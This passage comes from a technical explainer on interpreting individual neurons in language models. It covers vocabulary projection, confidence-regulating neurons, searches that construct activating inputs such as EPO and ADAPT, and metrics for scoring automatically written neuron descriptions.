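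Each of the three causes has its own remedy. Using several corpora shows whether a pattern depends on one corpus, and sampling weaker activations shows whether it holds beyond a small cluster of extreme sentences. Mixing in random passages shows how often a reader finds patterns unrelated to the neuron.

### Neurons for words, positions and topics

Voita and colleagues sorted neurons into types in Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron is either exactly zero or active. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of neurons never fired on 20 million tokens of varied text. They call these neurons dead, but note that some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the corpus. By the estimate above, a neuron could fire once per 7 million tokens and have a 5 percent chance of never firing in the corpus.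 The second half of the network had almost no dead neurons.

This figure doesn't carry over directly to current models, because their gated neurons are rarely at exactly zero. Even within the OPT family, the 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. It normalizes its vectors at a different point in each block, so a small design choice can change how many dead neurons researchers find.

Other early neurons detect a particular token or sequence of tokens (an n-gram). To count as a token detector, a neuron had to fire at least 95 percent of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95 percent of its activations. A list of top examples doesn't test both conditions. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors among about 2.4 million neurons. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter.

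The activation of positional neurons depends on a token's position in the text rather than its identity. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these neurons covered every position, and none was redundant. Larger models tracked exact position less. Voita and colleagues point out that positional neurons don't fit the key-value account, because no pattern in the text activates them and their output vectors don't seem to promote any meaningful set of words.

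Another approach is to look for neurons that reappear when the same model is trained again. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 that started from different random weights. They measured how strongly each neuron's activations correlated with those of every neuron in the other copies over 100 million tokens. As a baseline, they repeated this with the other copies' neurons randomly rotated. They counted a neuron as universal if its average best correlation beat the baseline by more than 0.5, a threshold they say has no principled basis. About 1.3 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 medium and 4.2 percent in GPT-2 small passed.

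Most of the universal neurons had clear meanings:

- Many responded to a single word or part of a word, especially in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there was a neuron that responded most to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it.
- Some responded to the previous token, for example if it contained a comma.
- Others responded to position, to grammatical features such as negation and plurals, or to topics such as medicine or places in Japan.

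Gurnee and colleagues see the low percentage as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. But a neuron without a counterpart in another copy may still have a clear meaning, so this study can't show what share of neurons is interpretable.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that these neurons appear early in training, that more than 80 percent stay universal from one stage to the next, and that ablating them makes predictions significantly worse. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matches neurons between OPT and Pythia, two separately developed model families. In larger Pythia models, the matched neurons affected a more specific set of tokens, while the average specificity of the other neurons stayed near zero. This measure covers only a neuron's output, so some of the other neurons may still respond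 to specific inputs.

### Reading the output vector

The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's vector with a neuron's output vector gives the neuron's direct effect on that token's logit, per unit of activation. Sorting the vocabulary by this effect puts the tokens the neuron promotes most at one end and those it suppresses most at the other. Researchers call this method vocabulary projection.

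The neuron worked through earlier had the output vector (0.5, −1, 0) and an activation of 5.28 or −5.28, depending on its up input. With three made-up tokens, its effects would be:

| Token | Token's vector | Dot product | Effect at 5.28 | Effect at −5.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| again | (2, −1, 1) | 2 | +10.56 | −10.56 |
| the | (0.4, 0.2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| never | (−1, 1, 0) | −1.5 | −7.92 | +7.92 |

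A negative activation reverses the order of the list. The model also normalizes the residual stream before this step, which rescales all the effects. Only the differences between tokens' logits matter, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Gurnee and colleagues found three common shapes in these lists. Prediction neurons promote a small group of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and hardly affect the rest. Suppression neurons suppress such a group instead, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing the others. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last layers.

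Suppression neurons are easy to misread from examples alone. They fired much more often when the next token was one of those they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they fire when such a token is likely but not certain, and make the model less sure of it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example from Llama-3.1-8B. Removing two neurons in layer 29 raised the probability of "fractions" in one sentence from 21 to 74 percent. Someone who saw only top examples full of fractions would probably guess that the neurons promote the word.

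Voita and colleagues found something similar in token detectors. One that fires on "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which could come next, and suppresses "weather" itself. More than 80 percent of the token detectors suppressed the tokens that activate them. The residual stream first represents the current token but must eventually predict the next one, so these neurons seem to help remove information about the current token. Earlier studies missed this because they looked only at the promoted tokens.

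The token list becomes less useful further from the output, because a neuron in an early layer may mainly affect later layers. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that switch off attention heads, the units of an attention layer that move information between positions. These neurons make a head attend to the first token, from which it usually gets almost no information, and this effect isn't visible in the list of tokens they promote.

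### Neurons that regulate confidence

Even in the last layer, the token list can miss what a neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron there with an unusually large output vector that had almost no direct effect on any token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how such neurons affect the output in several models, including GPT-2 small and LLaMA2 7B.

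This happens because the normalization step before the unembedding divides the residual vector by a measure of its size. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream have almost no effect on the logits. A neuron that adds a large vector in those dimensions makes the residual vector longer without favouring any token. The normalization then divides the residual vector by a larger number, so all the logits shrink and the probabilities move closer together.

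Suppose the residual vector has length 10 and the two leading tokens have logits of 4 and 2. If only these two tokens are possible, their probabilities are 88 and 12 percent. A neuron then adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to the residual vector, in dimensions that don't affect the logits. The total length becomes √(10² + 17.3²), or 20, so the logits halve to 2 and 1. The probabilities become 73 and 27 percent, and the order of the tokens stays the same.

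Stolfo and colleagues call these entropy neurons, since entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. To test the explanation, they set each neuron to its average activation, once with the normalization factor free to change and once with it held fixed. Holding the factor fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

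One entropy neuron in GPT-2 small seems to make the model's predictions less confident. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss from that mistake. It also fires when a passage repeats and the model's predictions become very confident. Preventing the neuron's activation from rising above its usual level in repeated passages cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70 percent.

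A second group, token frequency neurons, does affect the logits directly, but the token list can still be misleading. One such neuron in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This brings the predictions closer to how often each token occurs in general, because the model tends to give common tokens too much probability. A reader who saw only the token list could wrongly conclude that the neuron pushes the model towards unusual words.

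If a neuron's output vector is long but its effects on the logits are tiny, the neuron may act through the normalization.

### Separating several meanings in one neuron

The token list of a polysemantic neuron mixes several groups of words. Avrahamy and colleagues introduced ROTATE in April 2026 to separate these groups using only the model's weights. The method relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far more extreme than the rest. Vectors known to promote a single concept tend to have high kurtosis across the vocabulary. The median such vector had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95 percent in OLMo-7B.

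ROTATE starts with one of the neuron's vectors, w, and searches for a rotated version of it, v, that minimizes:

loss = −λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v) + (1 − cosine similarity of v and w)

The first term favours vectors that affect only a few tokens strongly. The second keeps v pointing in nearly the same direction as w, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The method then masks the tokens that stood out most and searches again, so it finds a new group each time. Avrahamy and colleagues repeated this 50 times per vector and call the results vocabulary channels.

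The channels were tested on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model wrote 40 texts that fitted each channel's description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. In the two Llama layers, 71 and 58 percent of channels passed, and in the Gemma layers 46 and 47 percent. Features from sparse autoencoders did worse overall, passing 33 to 49 percent of the time, and a random baseline passed at most 25 percent of the time.

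Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from a neuron's gate vector. The activation fell almost to zero on the examples they had assigned to that channel and hardly changed on the others. Some of the fall was expected because they had assigned each example to the channel it matched best, so the lack of change elsewhere is better evidence that the channels are separate. To test the output, they had the model generate text from a neuron's output vector. Removing one channel made that channel's words 87 to 90 percent less frequent, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent.

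Combining these channels produced the descriptions that did well on weaker activations. On the strongest activations, these descriptions nearly tied with ones that a language model wrote from both top examples and token lists. ROTATE finds its channels without running the model on any text, but its description of each channel also uses top-activating examples from a corpus of 2 million tokens. The comparison supports splitting a neuron into parts before describing it, but doesn't show that the weights alone are enough to describe it.

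## Constructing an input that activates a neuron

A corpus search can only find text that somebody has already written. Constructing an input avoids this limit. The researcher starts from a random input and changes it step by step to raise the neuron's activation, as feature visualization does with pixels. For a gated neuron, the researcher does a second run that lowers the activation, to find an input that makes it strongly negative.

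Gradient ascent is difficult to apply to text because it changes the input in small steps, while text can only change by whole tokens. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a neuron's activation is the sum of the two coordinates. Both tokens give an activation of 1. Gradient ascent from the first token moves to (2, 1) and then (3, 2), where the activation is 5, but neither point is a token. The nearest token to (3, 2) is (1, 0), so rounding to a real token returns the activation to 1.

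### Optimizing vectors that match no word

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, measured how far such optimized vectors are from real words. Looking up a word in BERT's embedding table is equivalent to multiplying the table by a list of 30,522 numbers, one per vocabulary entry, with a 1 for the chosen word and 0 for all others. Feature textualization lets these numbers take any value. For each of 924 units, the researchers put one such artificial word between BERT's start and end markers and ran 5,000 steps of gradient ascent without a regularizer. They also tried every real word on each unit.

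The artificial words produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the real word that activated each unit most. Their vectors were only about 1.3 times as long as those of real words, so length doesn't explain the gap. Their average cosine similarity to the closest real word was 0.12, while "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7 percent of the units, the real word closest to the artificial word wasn't the one that activated the unit most.

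Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT don't encode words. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a unit could respond to only one word and still respond far more strongly to a vector that BERT never receives. The researchers acknowledge that their vectors may be like the noise images that fool image classifiers. They also studied coordinates of the MLP layers' output, which has no privileged basis, rather than MLP neurons.

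They then optimized inputs for groups of units. For each of 100 words, they chose the units that the word activated most, relative to the highest activation any word gave that unit. With groups of 10 units, the original word was never the closest word to the optimized vector. It was the closest 67 percent of the time with 250 units and 65 percent with 450. They suggest that BERT may encode a word in a cluster of 250 to 450 neurons. But each added unit constrains the input further, so it could be possible to identify a word from the activations of any large enough group, even one with no special role in encoding that word.

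### Gradually forcing a choice of word

An earlier method makes the search end on real words. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) studied Imaginet, a small recurrent model trained on image captions, in which one half predicts the next word and the other predicts what the picture looks like. When they optimized vectors without restricting them to real words and then replaced each with the nearest word, the results activated units less than phrases from the captions did.

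They therefore optimized a probability distribution p over the vocabulary for each position. The model receives a blend of all the word vectors, weighted by a formula called the Gumbel-softmax:

weights = softmax((log p + noise) / τ)

The softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The noise is a fresh random number for each word, drawn so that the word with the largest weight is a random sample from p. The temperature τ falls during the search, which concentrates the weights on one word. For example, if p gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then without noise the weights equal these probabilities at τ = 1. At τ = 0.5 they are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at τ = 0.1 the first word has 99.9 percent of the weight. Early in the search the gradient can be used to compare many words at once, and by the end the model receives almost exactly one word.

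This method produced higher activations than the best phrases in the captions. One target was the score for "race" as the next word, which is an output of the model rather than a hidden neuron. The best caption phrase, "finish line at a horse", scored 9.45. The constructed phrase, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", scored 13.32 and showed that the unit responds to motorbikes as well as horses. (The misspelling "motocycles" comes from Imaginet's vocabulary.) A longer list of caption phrases might also have revealed the motorbikes.

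The constructed phrases also helped distinguish words that matter from words that merely appear alongside them. The caption phrases that most activated the picture-predicting half of the model contained "a" and "and", as captions usually do. The constructed phrases rarely contained such words, so the words seem not to affect this half. Phrases constructed for the word-predicting half sometimes included such words in the right place, such as "under an" before "umbrella".

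Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to adapt feature visualization to BERT, a much larger model. Thompson and colleagues consider that attempt unsuccessful.

### Swapping one token at a time

Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024, only ever runs the model on real tokens. It uses the gradient to suggest which token to replace and then measures the effect of each replacement. Each prompt gets a score:

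score = activation − λ × cross-entropy

Cross-entropy measures how unlikely a language model finds the text. It is the average, over all tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. If every token had a probability of 5 percent, the cross-entropy would be 3.0. Ordinary passages of 12 tokens average 3.7 for Pythia-12B, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The constant λ sets how much activation the search will give up for more fluent text. Because the best balance differs between neurons, EPO uses eight values of λ at once, from 0.1 to 10:

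1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient for every vocabulary token at every position, and list the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, replacing one token in each copy with a random choice from the list for that position.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies and keep the best one for each value of λ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has run for 300 rounds.

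As a small example, suppose a neuron responds to phrases that introduce an example, and the current prompt is "some fruits, for now". The gradient suggests three replacements for the last token. With made-up values and three settings of λ, the scores are:

| Candidate | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| some fruits, for instance | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 1 | −5 |
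| some fruits, for eg | 7 | 5 | 6.5 | 2 | −8 |
| some fruits, for ejemplo | 8 | 9 | 7.1 | −1 | −19 |

Each of the three candidates scores best at one value of λ, so the search keeps them all. They form a Pareto frontier, meaning that none of them is worse than another on both activation and fluency. The search would discard a fourth candidate with an activation of 6 and a cross-entropy of 6, because "for eg" has a higher activation and a lower cross-entropy. The search ends with a range of prompts, from fluent ones with lower activations to garbled ones with higher activations.

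For the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B, prompts with a cross-entropy of about 4 reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than comparable passages in 500 million tokens of real text. Prompts that combined several phrases, such as "ie for example", also activated the neuron strongly. Thompson and colleagues infer that the neuron detects several phrases separately.

A prompt can activate a neuron strongly without making clear what the neuron responds to. For a neuron in layer 3, EPO also beat the best real passage, but its prompts mixed list numbers, words like "modules" and the word "depending", with no clear common meaning. Much of EPO's advantage can also come from unnatural text. When Thompson and colleagues targeted random directions in the residual stream and only allowed prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, a search through 100 million tokens of real text did slightly better than EPO.

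EPO also gets stuck easily. In 60 runs started from different random prompts, the highest activation of the "example" neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. One reason is that an important word may consist of two tokens. Replacing either token alone makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search never replaces both. EPO restarts from a single surviving prompt every 30 rounds to explore more widely, but one run still isn't enough to conclude that a neuron has no stronger trigger.

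### Improving the search

Later work has mostly tested these searches on sparse autoencoder features. Researchers expect each feature to have one meaning, which makes it easier to judge whether a search has found that meaning. The results may not carry over fully to polysemantic neurons.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) selected 205 features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for *ContextBench*. The features differ in how often they fire, how many different words activate them and how much text they respond to. They also modified EPO in two ways so that it could replace several tokens at once. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist shows the current prompts to GPT-4o and adds GPT-4o's variations to the search. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens with the highest activations and a few random ones every 15 rounds, and has another language model fill in the rest.

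On the 102 Gemma features, EPO beat the strongest corpus examples 96 percent of the time, and EPO-Inpainting beat them 97 percent of the time. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60 percent of features. GPT-4o alone beat the corpus examples only 17 percent of the time, even when given corpus examples and an automatic description of each feature.

Some of the constructed prompts also corrected earlier descriptions. The corpus examples for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but prompts about famous people from the past activated it more. Another feature had a misleading description and mostly fired on the number "1".

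These comparisons included only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Graham and colleagues chose this range to match human writing, but 9 is almost five standard deviations above the average Thompson and colleagues measured for short passages, although the two studies used different models.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, investigated why gradient-based searches get stuck. They studied greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which is equivalent to EPO with a single prompt and no fluency term. The gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change, but replacing a token is a large jump, so the estimate is often wrong. In a test on 50 features, the replacements that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across the gradient's 1,024 top-ranked suggestions, though the highest-ranked ones produced a disproportionate share of the largest gains. The gradient also undervalued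 some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

GCG's results also depend on chance. Runs from the same starting prompt typically ended with activations that differed by 20 percent of the strongest corpus example's activation. In 62 percent of cases, starting from text that a language model had written worked better than starting from random tokens.

ADAPT starts without gradients, building many short prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability and keeping the prompts that activate the feature most. It then alternates at random between replacements chosen using the gradient and replacements drawn from the model's predictions. It also keeps three groups of prompts separate, so that variations of one early success don't replace all the other prompts. On 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70 percent of features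 and than EPO for 79 percent.

GCG beat EPO on 63 percent of features in the ADAPT study, but on only 6 percent in *ContextBench*. The main reason for the difference is probably that Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency, while Graham and colleagues excluded most of GCG's output as unnatural. Cardoso and colleagues also ran GCG on six independent prompts and kept the best, whereas EPO's prompts tend to become variations of one another.

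Cardoso and colleagues found that adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not make the search more reliable or the results easier to understand in their tests. On 50 features that were mostly hard to activate, stronger penalties led to lower activations. Three raters, including one of the researchers, also scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples). A moderate penalty made no significant difference to GCG's ratings, while ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher.

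The raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and its top corpus examples, so they were judging whether a prompt fitted a known pattern. That is easier than discovering the pattern from the prompt. ADAPT applies a fluency penalty late in its search, and the experiment doesn't rule out that a penalty helps at that stage.

### Constructing sounds

Gradient ascent on an input is also called activation maximization, especially in work on speech. It is easier to apply to sound than to text because sound has no tokens. But most possible spectrograms don't sound like speech, so an unrestricted search still produces noise.

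In *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019), Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues constructed inputs for a network that recognizes 35 spoken commands. They maximized the network's score for each command rather than the activation of a hidden neuron. They either changed the spectrogram directly or changed a short list of numbers that a decoder trained on real speech turned into a spectrogram. They then checked whether a second network, trained in the same way, recognized the same command.

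| Method | Original network recognizes the command | Second network recognizes it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the spectrogram directly | 96.8% | 7.6% |
| Use a decoder trained on speech | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Most of the spectrograms from the direct method therefore relied on quirks of one network. Those from the decoder had the horizontal bands typical of speech, but the decoder had learned these bands from recordings, so they aren't evidence of what the recognizer detects.

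A spectrogram doesn't record how the sound waves line up in time, so it can't be played directly. Soomro and colleagues used WaveNet, a network that generates audio, to turn their spectrograms into sound. Listeners rated the clips from 1 (completely unclear) to 5 (excellent). With the decoder, 23 of the 35 commands averaged above 1.5, but only one did without it. Real recordings scored only about 4 after passing through WaveNet, so some of what a listener hears comes from the conversion.

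The method did reveal some weaknesses in the recognizer. When the researchers constructed inputs for "up", "tree" and "go", the second network often classified them as other commands. The researchers also optimized recordings that the network had misclassified, and plotted how these moved. They concluded that differences between speakers had caused many of the errors, though this relies on judging the plots by eye.

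Krug and Stober (2020), in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, applied the approach to hidden neurons. For each speech sound, they found the five neurons in the second layer that responded most and constructed one spectrogram for all five. The spectrogram for the vowel in "cat" had strong bands near 700 and 1,900 hertz, typical resonances of that vowel. The one for "t" showed several sudden drops in loudness across most frequencies. In deeper layers the spectrograms became repetitive and unnatural, so Krug and Stober left them out. They warn that a stronger regularizer might make these spectrograms look more natural but could also make them misleading.

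Wav2vec 2.0 takes a waveform as its input, so an input constructed for it can be played directly as audio. *Rough experiments in feature audiation* (2021) describes the results for individual units in early transformer layers as "faintly speech-like". Keeping one unit active throughout a clip produced chaotic sounds with some repetition. The experiment had no listening test, and nobody could tell from these sounds alone what a unit detects. Real recordings were easier to interpret in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023), where the clips that most activated some neurons shared an easily heard speech sound.

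### When to construct an input

Constructing inputs for every neuron in a model is slow. One EPO run on Pythia-12B took about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor. At that speed, one run for each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons would take 1,024 days, and covering both poles would take twice as long. A corpus search, by contrast, collects examples for all the neurons at once.

A constructed input is most useful for a few neurons whose corpus examples don't answer a specific question. It can reveal a rare trigger, such as "exmaple", or test separately two things that usually occur together in the corpus. Inputs can also be written without a gradient search. Researchers at the company Goodfire have written some that activate neurons more strongly than the strongest examples in a 10-billion-token corpus.

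If only an artificial vector or a string of unrelated tokens produces the high activation, the neuron may never activate that strongly in normal use. A researcher can check by putting each part of the constructed input into ordinary sentences and measuring the activation again. For the "race" unit, some sentences would be about horses and others about motorbikes. If both kinds raise the activation, both topics are real triggers. If neither does, the unit may respond only to a combination that the model rarely encounters.

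## Writing and scoring descriptions of neurons

To explain a neuron from a list of examples, someone has to work out what the examples have in common. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had an expert do this by hand for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that speed, describing both poles of the model's 458,752 neurons would take about 55,000 hours. Researchers therefore use language models to write the descriptions, and usually to score them too, because checking so many by hand is just as impractical.

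### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed the procedure that most later work builds on. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, with GPT-4 as the model that wrote and tested the descriptions. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarize the steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and keep the 20 that most activate the neuron.
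2. Show GPT-4 these passages with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron fires on.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some evaluation passages, and have it predict the neuron's activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. In this role the model is called the simulator.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This is the description's score.

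The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't", and its description is "the word 'stop'". For one short sentence, the numbers might be:

| | Please | don't | stop | at | this | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

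The correlation is 0.63. Without the last word it would be 1, although the description would be just as wrong, so the score depends heavily on the choice of passages. Predicting 5 instead of 10 for both uses of "stop" would not change the score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

Bills and colleagues also used a more demanding test, in which they replaced the neuron's activations inside GPT-2 XL with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed:

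ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations / change with the neuron's average activation)

A score of 1 means using the predictions leaves the model's output unchanged, and 0 means they do no better than the neuron's average activation. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute. They also confirmed that people preferred descriptions with higher scores.

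Most neurons fire so rarely that a few random passages may contain no activations. The evaluation set was therefore usually half top-activating passages and half random ones, a mixture called top-and-random.

OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. The average score was 0.151, and about 1,700 neurons (0.6 percent) scored at least 0.8. Scores were lower for neurons in later layers and in larger models. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

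Bills and colleagues also looked for directions in layer 10 that were easier to describe than its neurons. They alternated between describing a direction and adjusting it to better match the simulator's predictions. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. However, the search optimized the score, so the higher scores don't show that the model uses these directions more than it uses neurons.

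### Describing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, extended the procedure to a much newer model with gated neurons. They described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and found that the two descriptions were sometimes related. For example, one neuron had its most negative activations on text about the Pacific Northwest, such as mentions of Puget Sound, and its most positive ones on phrases like "east coast" and "eastern sierra".

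They made three main changes. They put brackets around the most active tokens instead of listing a number for every token, which improved the scores. They also generated 25 candidate descriptions for each pole and kept the best. For one neuron in layer 31, one candidate mentioned technical documentation and scored 0.01, while another listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" and scored 0.86. Finally, they trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the simulator, and GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions like the best ones from an earlier round. The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

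On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The automatic description was better for 75 of the neurons. The expert, who was one of the researchers, could see the simulator's scores and revise each description, but made only about three attempts per neuron, compared with 25 automatic candidates. The simulator had also been trained on automatic descriptions, which may have favoured them. With a larger simulator that lacked this training, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the automatic descriptions scored 0.38 and the expert's 0.34.

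The same descriptions scored 0.61 or 0.38 depending on the simulator, so the rise from 0.151 to 0.61 does not show that descriptions became four times better. Feldhus and Kopf also point out that the simulator is itself a model that nobody fully understands. A high score may reflect the simulator's ability to guess patterns rather than the quality of the description.

The evaluation set also favoured the strongest activations, with 20 top-activating passages for every five random ones. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. They concluded that practical uses need descriptions that also exclude contexts where a neuron doesn't matter.

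### Allowing several meanings

A single short description fits a polysemantic neuron poorly. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) therefore gives each neuron five descriptions. PRISM takes 1,000 passages from the top 1 percent by average activation and sorts them into five groups by meaning. A language model then describes each group from its 20 most activating passages.

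To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fitted it and compared them with 1,000 random texts. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a fitting text activates the neuron more than a random one, so guessing gives 0.5. They tested a selection of neurons from three layers of each model:

| Neurons | Best of PRISM's five descriptions | Average of PRISM's five | Earlier method, one description |
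|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 (Bills and colleagues) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 (a method called Output-Centric) |

The best of five attempts has an advantage over a single attempt, but their average is not a clear improvement. For Llama, the average is close to chance. This may be partly due to how PRISM ranks passages. Each passage is 512 tokens long, so one with a single very strong activation can rank below one with many weak activations.

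PRISM also measures how similar the five descriptions are. OpenAI had listed one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it ranged from numbers and time periods to indefinite articles. Seven people rated the groups for eight neurons and learned features, and they mostly agreed with PRISM about which ones had varied meanings. However, PRISM always makes five groups, even when a neuron has more or fewer than five meanings.

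*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary from neuron to neuron. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions of a neuron's top examples and splits them into separate conditions. A clustering program groups similar conditions, and GPT-4o revises one description per group for up to five rounds, guided by that description's simulation scores. Liu and colleagues applied this method to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three models.

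Revising NeuronScope's descriptions raised their average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer Liu and colleagues tested. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from 0.453 to 0.508. They compared NeuronScope with Transluce's method only through examples, not scores.

NeuronScope found about 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama, but 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These counts may overstate how many unrelated things a neuron responds to. For one Llama neuron, Transluce's method produced a single description: the names of certain American towns, mostly in contexts such as universities. NeuronScope produced three: the town of Rolla, towns known for an institution, and towns anywhere in the world. The second and third each include or overlap with the one before, so all three may describe a single pattern.

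### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens. Description A fits 50 of those 100 tokens and no others. Description B fits all 100, but also fits 100 tokens on which the neuron doesn't fire. Two measures separate these errors. Precision is the share of tokens fitting the description on which the neuron fires, and recall is the share of the neuron's firing tokens that fit the description. The F1 score combines the two:

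F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Measure | A (too narrow) | B (too broad) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation over all tokens | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| AUC as in PRISM, with ties counting half | 0.997 | 0.75 |

The two descriptions have the same F1 score. A test on top-activating examples measures only recall, so B gets a perfect score even though it is too broad. Adding random tokens barely helps, because B wrongly fits only about 1 percent of the tokens on which the neuron is inactive. A sample of 25 random tokens has about a 22 percent chance of including even one such error.

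*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) turns these two errors into tests of the metrics. It shows that most published evaluations compare a list of the neuron's activations with a list of labels marking where the described concept is present. The missing labels test starts from the correct concept and randomly removes half of its labels, which gives a description like A. The extra labels test adds as many wrong labels as there were right ones, which gives a description like B. A sound metric should give a lower score in both tests. To pass, its score had to fall noticeably for more than 90 percent of neurons, both in real vision and language models and in simulations.

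Only five of 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall over all possible thresholds. The others failed in different ways:

- Recall never dropped in the extra labels test. When people judge only whether a description fits the top examples, they are measuring recall.
- Precision often failed to drop in the missing labels test. So did PRISM's two measures, AUC and the difference in average activation.
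- Accuracy failed both tests, because the many tokens that neither fit the description nor activate the neuron dominate it.
- Correlation failed the extra labels test when the sample was top-and-random, although it passed on a uniform sample.

Most failures occurred because neurons fire rarely. For neurons active on more than 10 percent of inputs, every metric except recall passed the simulated extra labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons with known functions to check how reliably each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation scored 0.88 out of 1 on a uniform sample but only 0.66 on a top-and-random one.

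These results leave open whether PRISM's best descriptions cover everything their neurons respond to, and whether many of Transluce's descriptions are too broad. A metric can pass both tests and still be flawed. For example, cosine similarity is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

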